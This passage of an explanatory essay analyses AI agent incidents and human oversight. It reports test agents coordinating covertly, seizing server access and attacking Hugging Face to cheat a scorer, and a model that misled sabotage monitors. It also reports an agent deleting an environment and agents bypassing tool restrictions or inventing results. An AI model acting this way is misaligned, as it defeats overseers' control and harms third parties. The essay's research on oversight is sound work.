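The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise. The alarm concerned a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections. Responders had established that the agents came from ExploitGym and were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons. Plausibly, they thought the alarm had an innocent explanation, because a hacking test normally produces activity that looks like hacking.

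To avoid hindsight bias, a critic has to ignore what the responders learned later. Agents had obtained administrator rights the day before, but by OpenAI's account, its responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. We also don't know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. If staff had investigated 50 that summer and only one mattered, their advice looks more reasonable than if this was their only alarm. Even so, agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating through a shared server, which the test did not require.

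The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or realise the significance of the agents' communication. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a damaged server with some known holes, and repaired it on that basis. In Leveson's terms, their picture of the process was wrong because feedback from lower in the organisation had not reached them.

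OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be true, but staff had already received an alarm two weeks before the intrusion, so another would have helped only if they had responded differently.

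### What METR examined at OpenAI

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company studying the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

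Anthropic's original explanation, that the models had misunderstood where they were, would not explain this incident. The instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability. According to METR, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they expected it to reject answers obtained by the wrong method. The agents went to great lengths to defeat this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not set up.

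METR also identified impossible tasks as a cause, which people had created unintentionally. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the specified way. An agent with an impossible task had a strong reason to look for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find the board.

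OpenAI's training had made the models more likely to behave this way. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI had also trained that model to be highly persistent.

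A fault in the model is therefore hard to separate here from a fault in the organisation. The model's readiness to break out resembles one of Reason's latent conditions. Faulty exercises and the rewards attached to them created it, and it did little harm until the model encountered an impossible task, a vulnerable server and other agents with the same problem.

METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught some of its errors and expect they missed others.

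The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, which is the most important limit. Independent researchers have examined what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew on 27 June and why tests restarted on 7 July. The case against the company has therefore been checked less by outsiders than the case against the models.

### What each repair would have prevented

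One way to compare causes is to ask what would have happened if somebody had changed one thing and left the rest alone.

| Change | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| The network stays closed as planned | Would have prevented all four, in Anthropic's view | OpenAI tried this, and agents got out through a previously unknown flaw |
| The model stops when it has good evidence that a target is real or off limits | Would have limited the damage, though some access might come first | Would very probably have prevented the attack, since agents recognised that it was out of scope |
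| The instructions say which systems are in scope | Would probably have kept Claude off the internet, in Anthropic's view | Agents already had clear instructions about the permitted method and worked around them |
| The task is solvable, or the model can abandon it | Might have prevented the January incident | Would have removed many agents' reason to look for a way to cheat |
| Staff stop the tests after the first alarm and keep them stopped | Nobody received an alarm | Stopping on 27 June would have prevented the July attack |

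In Anthropic's case, a closed network would have prevented all of the harm, and a well-behaved model would have prevented most of it. Shares of blame would overlap, as Verizon's categories do, so it is more useful to ask what a particular organisation can repair. For Irregular, the cause to address is the open connection, because it can close its network but can't retrain Claude. It also shouldn't rely on a model behaving well, because it runs these tests to find out what the model can do.

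Once a model is released, customers give it internet access on purpose. Anthropic can no longer prevent incidents by closing the network, so the model's behaviour matters more. The company thinks these faults are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and the usual filters are on, but it still concluded that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail.

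The value of each repair also depends on the other. Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These rates are much higher than in ordinary tests because the models had no legitimate way to succeed. Suppose a testing company leaves 20 tests of this kind online by mistake. At those rates, Mythos 5 would cause harm in 16 of them on average, and a newer model in 6. If the company left only 5 online, the averages would fall to 4 and 1.5. Switching to a newer model would therefore avoid 10 harmful runs if the company made 20 mistakes, but only 2.5 if it made 5.

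The calculation assumes that the two protections work independently, which isn't always true. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them too. The same fault that led to the attack would have disabled one of the defences against it, much as a busy day weakened all three checkers in the earlier example.

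### Excusing the model, excusing the company

Critics of the sociotechnical view can use Anthropic's July account as evidence. The account described a misunderstanding between two companies, several missed checks and a model with false information. This was all true, but it made the model's behaviour seem like a natural result of the circumstances. A company satisfied with this account could have closed the network and released the next model with the same faults.

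The objection applies to a careless version of the systems view, but not to Leveson's method, which treats software as a controller like any other. Mythos 5 received many signs that it was on the real internet and explained them away, which is as much a finding about the system as the open connection is. The July account was wrong to treat the model's false belief as fixed, because the model could have tested it.

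Blameless review may have encouraged this mistake. Investigators ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, and they promise no punishment so that people will speak openly. They can be fair to staff in this way without giving a model's account of itself the same benefit of the doubt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The researchers could also rerun the model hundreds of times with different evidence, which nobody can do with an engineer.

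Talk of rogue AI can excuse a company just as easily. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and attributed the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Even if both descriptions are correct, the events were not all unexpected by July. Staff had seen much of what led up to the attack: the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, the use of the server as a stepping stone in June, and the takeover in the first week of July.

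OpenAI had also chosen the test conditions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The company had a good reason to leave these out, since it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. But without them, the network, the alarms and the people who answer them matter more, because little else is left to stop a model.

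Both kinds of explanation can suit the people who give them. Lahav's "human error" sounds like an admission, but the error took a day to fix, and the explanation reassures customers that the underlying method is sound. Anthropic cited its findings about misaligned models as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown in AI development. A motive doesn't make a claim false, so the explanations have to be judged on the evidence. For Anthropic's incidents, the evidence supports both an organisational failure and a fault in the models. It gives much less support to an individual's mistake as the main explanation, because any such mistake lasted for months and got past two companies' checks. Both the company's fault and the models' are clearer at OpenAI, because staff had warnings and the models recognised the limits they were breaking.

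### Amazon's coding agent

The same dispute has arisen over an AI tool in everyday use. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, not AI. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or a manual change.

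Amazon's point about permissions is sound, like the point about Irregular's network, because narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whoever or whatever made the change. Its comparison with other tools is weaker. An engineer working by hand could also have deleted the environment, but engineers in the same position might choose to do so less often than Kiro. If they do, Kiro contributed to the outage even though the permissions were wrong.

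Calling the outage a user's error also leaves out Amazon's own policy. The company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such a target increases the number of agents working with their users' permissions, so mistakes in those permissions matter more. There is no public evidence that the target led this engineer to use Kiro. The target is still a reason to review permissions before encouraging thousands of people to share them with an agent, and that review is up to managers rather than the user.

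### What incident counts can show

Counting incidents doesn't settle these disputes. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which documented 44 incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes them as cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment or inventing results. The number is good evidence that such behaviour is not limited to one model. It can't show that models cause most AI incidents, because METR was looking for misbehaviour by models. A researcher who collected cases of wrong permissions or ignored alarms would have a different list, and some incidents would be on both.

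Databases that record who was responsible have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta, for example, leaves out the engineer. Totals from thousands of such entries would partly reflect the incidents and partly the editors' rules for assigning responsibility.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's count rose from three in July to four in September, although the fourth incident had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. If other developers do similar searches, the number of known incidents could rise even while models and networks become safer. It also matters whether a table counts incidents or test runs. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, four models and a single testing company, so a table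 that counted runs would give that company more than half the weight.

The greatest difficulty is that counting cases can't rank factors present in every case. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved an open network and a model that attacked a real system. To compare these factors, researchers need runs that change one and keep the other the same. Anthropic's reruns provide this comparison for the models. Nobody can rerun 27 June at OpenAI with a different person on call, or with company leaders who already knew about the message board. Evidence about models will therefore probably accumulate faster than evidence about the organisations that test them. Companies could narrow the gap by recording every alarm about an AI agent, including those staff dismiss, along with what staff knew at the time and the reasons for their decision.

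## Whether a human in the loop catches an AI system's mistakes

AI agents choose their own steps, so developers can't test every possible sequence of actions before release. Somebody has to judge some of those actions as they come up. A rule can stop an agent from deleting files without permission, but only a person who knows the work can say whether a particular folder still matters. Asking that person takes a few seconds, while recovering a deleted folder may be impossible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept this case for oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, although most of the paper explains why present-day oversight fails.

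A person in the loop also gives people someone to appeal to. A loan applicant rejected by a model can ask a bank employee to review the decision, and the employee may know that the model ignores recent pay rises. Both arguments depend on the person noticing a mistake in time to act on it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The current text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that an overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, spot signs of malfunction, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

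Article 14 describes what the overseer must be able to do, but puts the duty on the provider. A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two such overseers to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under national or EU law.

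These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. So there is no record yet of how regulators enforce Article 14 or whether it prevents mistakes. Article 14 also will not cover most coding agents and office assistants, because the Act does not class them as high-risk.

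Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be easy to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual warns about the bias, but can hardly check whether an overseer still remembers the warning at the end of a long shift. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does too little about two causes of the bias: the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. A hospital that gives a doctor 90 seconds per scan encourages her to accept the system's answer, however well the provider has explained the danger.

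### Bainbridge, Green and Elish

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and power plants. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a machine when little is happening, and Bainbridge cited research showing that attention fades after about half an hour. They also get worse at taking over, because they no longer practise the work every day. Later operators of an automated plant will never have the experience of running it by hand that the first ones had.

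Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the company can't expect a person to check those decisions one by one and know which to reject.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow its plan, choice of tools and reasons, all of which appear faster than anyone can read them. The user takes shortcuts and gradually loses the knowledge needed to check the agent more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent will learn to sound confident.

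The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and haven't shown that it happens. Much of their evidence for lost skill comes from people using AI for their own work, such as students writing essays with a chatbot. It doesn't measure how many mistakes an overseer misses after six months on the job. Bainbridge's older point about attention requires only that the overseer be bored, so it is easier to defend.

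Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 such policies expect of people with research on what people can do. It concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies describe, and that the policies do harm because they let an agency defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require such evidence. A provider could provide that evidence by planting mistakes in front of typical users and reporting how many they caught.

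Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had rarely flown by hand at that height lost control of the aircraft. The public focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them without practice. An organisation that names an overseer to comply with the law puts that person in the same position unless it also gives them the means to do the job.

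### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two confirmation steps that operators came to perform by habit.

The machine's operators set up the treatment in one room and then typed the same settings at a console outside, so that the computer could compare the two. They complained that this took too long, so the manufacturer changed the software to let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. This made the step faster but removed most of its value as a check.

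The second step came after a fault. If the machine classed the fault as minor, it paused, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key. The screen showed "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 such interruptions on some days, nearly all harmless.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays when she wanted electrons, and quickly corrected it. Because of a software flaw, the quick correction left the machine wrongly set up. It fired, stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed P to proceed, and the machine fired again. The first firing had already given the patient an enormous overdose, and he died five months later.

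Habit explains why she pressed P so readily, since operators had learned to ignore the message after forty pointless interruptions a day. But even an operator who read it carefully would have been misled, because the display indicated too little radiation and the usual response to that was to continue. An earlier model had separate hardware that blocked the beam when the machine was wrongly set up, whereas the Therac-25 relied on its software. The repairs after the accidents included hardware of that kind, which protects the patient whatever the operator presses.

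### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the largest summary of older experiments. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses were mainly in decision tasks and tended to occur when the AI was better than the person. When the person was better, the combination usually gained.

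A reviewer who catches many of an AI system's mistakes can still make the results worse. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 50 of these errors but also overturns 10% of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 50 of the original errors and adds 90 new ones, for a total of 140. To avoid increasing the number of errors, she could overturn at most 50 correct decisions, or one in 18.

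The total counts all errors equally, which is reasonable for diagnosing a disease but less so for approving an agent's actions. Refusing a harmless action usually causes a short delay, while approving a harmful one may destroy a database. If each missed mistake did 20 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, the reviewer in the example would reduce the damage by nearly half, from 2,000 units to 1,090. So the average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found is evidence against asking a weaker judge to check every decision of a stronger one, but it doesn't show that dangerous actions should go ahead without human approval.

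A more recent trial tested whether training protects people from wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%.

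That gap may come partly from the influence of bad advice and partly from the lack of good advice in three cases. The trial can't separate the two effects because it had no group of doctors working without AI. It does show that doctors with 20 hours of training still fell well short of catching every planted error.

Some of the shortcuts people use are understandable because they work often enough to save time. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions fail when an agent departs from its plan or writes a test that its own bad code can pass, which are the cases an overseer is there to catch.

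### A trial of approving an agent's actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied this question with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through the same 18 actions over a day, covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant needed 11 of the actions for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan called overreach. They included reading the user's bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

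Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

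| | Person decides every action | AI model passes on doubtful actions | Person writes rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching requests shown | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Of these, approved | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 133 (67%) |
| All overreach blocked, with or without a request | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

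The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, probably because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This put off most decisions until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 chose "ask". People who had chosen "ask" also approved 24 of 56 requests for actions that they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take.

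The 67% approval rate could be misleading because it covers only the actions that the rule-writers' own rules sent to them, which leaves out anyone who had chosen "never" for a category. All 35 rule-writers faced the same seven overreaching actions, and 148 of the 245 (60%) went ahead by one route or another, compared with 40% among people who decided every action. The 60% figure counts every overreaching action, so choosing "never" can't distort it. This difference remained significant after statistical correction, but the smaller one between the rule-writers and the group with the AI model did not. Yan added extra people to the rule-writing group late in recruitment, though the result was similar without them.

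Fatigue is a poor explanation for these approvals, because participants made at most 18 decisions in a study of about 11 minutes. In the group with the AI model, the filter correctly passed all seven overreaching actions to people, who still approved nearly half. People probably approved many of the actions because they looked helpful. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

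Some of the approvals are therefore better described as changes of mind than as missed mistakes, which limits how far the trial applies to oversight of dangerous agents. The money and messages were imaginary, so the trial shows that people readily approve actions outside the original task when they have nothing at stake. A person looking at their own bank account might be stricter, or might approve just as quickly after a month of the same requests. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so an organisation can't use its staff's confidence to judge which arrangement protects them.

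### What goes wrong on real computers

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public user reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. It attributes each problem to the model, the harness that carries out the model's commands, the user's review, or a combination of these. The harness contributed to the problem in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review in 105.

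In 80 of the 105 reports, the user or their settings had approved actions automatically. Many programmers call this "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") and turn it on because a single session can otherwise bring hundreds of approval requests. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the file, which could install a program or send the user's passwords to a stranger.

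These numbers can't show how often people catch an agent's mistakes, because people post about the agent that erased their project but rarely about the deletion they refused. The reports do show that a person often had no chance to intervene. In 77 of them, an agent got around a restriction on its built-in tools by running a command instead, such as deleting through the command line when the normal delete function was blocked. Where these details were reported, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of the damage was irreversible.

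Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

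In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. Giving some requests extra scrutiny is a sensible use of limited attention when dangerous requests look dangerous, but it offers little protection against a harmful script with an ordinary name. The answers are also self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

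Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for requests made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This rate doesn't prove that users are approving requests without checking them, though people often take it that way. If 98 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98. To judge reviewers' care from their approval rate, one has to know how many of the requests deserved a refusal, as Yan did.

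Experience may change how users oversee an agent as well as weaken their oversight. Anthropic found that its experienced users approved more actions automatically than beginners did but also interrupted the agent more often, according to a report on managing the risks of AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job. That could be an improvement for slow jobs whose mistakes they can undo, but it won't stop an agent that does damage within a second.

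### 500 actions a day

How many of an agent's actions a person should review depends on how quickly their attention declines. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 500 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. Its owner can show a reviewer all 500, or use a filter to select the 25 most suspicious. Those 25 include only eight of the 10 harmful actions.

| | Reviewer sees all 500 | Reviewer sees the filter's 25 |
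|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in front of him | 10 | 8 |
| Share he catches | 40% | 90% |
| Harmful actions he stops | 4 | 7.2 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 6 | 2.8 |
| Time needed at 8 seconds each | 67 minutes | Just over 3 minutes |

With the filter, two harmful actions never reach the reviewer and he misses 0.8 of the eight that do, so 2.8 get through. Without it, he sees all ten but misses six. The eight seconds per action is roughly what Yan's participants took when they decided every action. If the reviewer spent the same 67 minutes on the 25 actions the filter sends him, he would have 160 seconds for each, enough to open the file and see what it contains.

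The advantage depends on both invented catch rates. If the reviewer caught only half of the harmful actions among the 25, six would get through, the same as with no filter. In Yan's trial, people who saw only what an AI model passed on blocked 54% of the overreach. At that rate, 5.7 of the ten harmful actions would get through, so the filter would save the reviewer an hour a day but make the agent hardly any safer. Yan's participants who saw fewer requests also didn't catch a larger share than those who saw all 18, though 18 is probably too few to tire anyone.

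The filter also has to select enough of the harmful actions. If only four of the ten were among the 25 it sent for review, a reviewer who caught 90% of those he saw would still miss some, and an average of 6.4 harmful actions would get through, more than if he had reviewed every action.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the trade-off between how many actions a human reviews and how reliably they review them. The simulated reviewer is fully reliable for a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests and a test set of 125 difficult actions, the best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. These percentages are high because Turan chose hard cases and the filter was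 weak at judging them. The finding that showing reviewers less can be safer follows from the assumption that they tire in this way, and nobody has yet measured how reliability declines in people who approve agents' actions.

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides a single malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. A cautious filter that sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions soon tires him, and after 50 harmless actions he misses the malicious one 40% of the time. With a filter that sends only 26%, he stays alert until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. His reliability then falls too, so the more selective filter forces the attacker to add more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

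Both the example and the simulation assume that everyone agrees which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It rated 87 safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. Human reviewers may differ less or more, but an organisation has to settle such disagreements before it can say what its reviewer should have caught.

### When review does help

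The reviewer has to know the work well enough to disagree with the machine. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, combining people with AI improved results when the person was the better judge. This is a reason to give each request to whoever knows the files, the patient or the customer, even if somebody else is free sooner. It is also a reason for regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for the reason Bainbridge gave. Practice takes working time, so a company that adopted AI to save time will be tempted to cut it.

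A reviewer who notices a mistake can do little about it without the power to stop the system. That power requires a working stop control, which Summer Yue lacked, and an employer who allows the reviewer to work slowly. A reviewer whose boss counts completed jobs has a reason to approve, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest separating the person who reviews an agent's work from anyone who benefits from its approval. People with the authority to stop a system can still make the wrong decision if they lack information, as when OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue after an alarm.

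A request for approval should show what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user can read a list of the files the agent changed or deleted instead of guessing a command's effects. The agent also sees the effects, and in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the changes were still held for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less often.

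Zhong and colleagues tested their own system, and the three remaining tasks show only that a user could have rejected the changes, since the user still has to recognise them as damage. Holding changes aside also can't undo the leak of a password, so in such cases YoloFS stops the agent and asks the user first. This suits the user's limited attention, because it interrupts them mainly for actions they can't undo.

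Several developers and governments divide tasks in a similar way. Singapore's guidance for AI agents, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. For sufficiently dangerous tasks, refusal is the most reliable of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

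Some measures improve the reviewer's judgement by slowing the job down. A reviewer can write down his own answer before he sees the AI's, which keeps the AI's answer from influencing his. Or the system can prompt him to state the assumption his approval rests on. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so if a company makes these measures optional, few staff may use them. The measures are easier to justify for five important decisions a day than for 500 small ones.

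An organisation can also measure whether its own reviewers catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, harmless if approved, among an agent's real requests and counting how many the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who refuses 18 of 20 probably has a true catch rate between about 70% and 99%. That range is wide, but it is better than relying on the reviewer's own opinion. The test is a form of surveillance, and a manager who punishes people for their results will teach them to refuse anything odd, including useful work. If the company instead uses the results to decide when a reviewer needs a break or when the requests need rewriting, the test would give it the evidence that Green wanted before anyone relied on a person to keep a system safe.

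## Whether security training makes organisations safer

Many companies run simulated phishing programmes, mainly to teach their staff to spot fraudulent emails. The security team or a vendor sends employees a harmless email that imitates a fraud, such as a notice that their account is locked. Software records who clicks the link, and sometimes who enters a password or reports the email. An employee who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the trick and lists the signs they missed. This is called *embedded training*, and it is a common remedy among people who see employees as the weakest link.

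The results depend on what the programme counts. A click often does no damage by itself, but typing a password into a fake page gives it to the attacker, and reporting the email can protect everyone else. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at an American university clicked on 12.5% of simulated phishing emails but entered login details in only 3% of cases where the email asked for them.

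### More clicks after the lesson

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. Only a randomly chosen half were shown a training page if they fell for one.

The half with training clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (about 5.2%) in the other half. These totals include people's first clicks, which came before any training, so the number of repeat clickers is a better guide to the training's effect. In the training half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

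One possible explanation is that the training page gave employees false reassurance. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is plausible but not established, because only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it. Employees also did not have to read the page, and the experiment did not test compulsory lessons.

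### The San Diego trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. In 2023 the hospital sent eight monthly simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. The training gave either general advice or a discussion of the email the person had just fallen for, as plain text or as an interactive exercise.

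Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, to roughly 12% compared with 14% without it. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more.

| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
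| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Ho and colleagues put the relative reduction at 9.5% after adjusting for the emails and other differences. In the earlier example of 200 employees who each have a 2% chance of falling for an email, that reduction would lower the attacker's chance of success only from 98.2% to 97.4%.

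The average gain is small partly because embedded training gives the lesson only to people who click. About a tenth of staff failed the first email, and the share who had failed at least once reached 56% only after the eighth, so in most months most of the "trained" employees had seen no training. If 30% of them had seen a lesson by a typical month and produced the whole gain, their click rate fell by roughly six percentage points, which would make the lesson fairly useful even though the programme was inefficient.

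Few employees studied the training material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one and didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because finishing a page of text brought no such benefit. But an interactive exercise requires an answer to every question, so the people who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a page.

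The hospital also required a yearly security course. Employees who had completed it within the past month did not do measurably better than those more than a year out of date. Because everyone had to take the course, this comparison can't show how people who had never taken it would behave.

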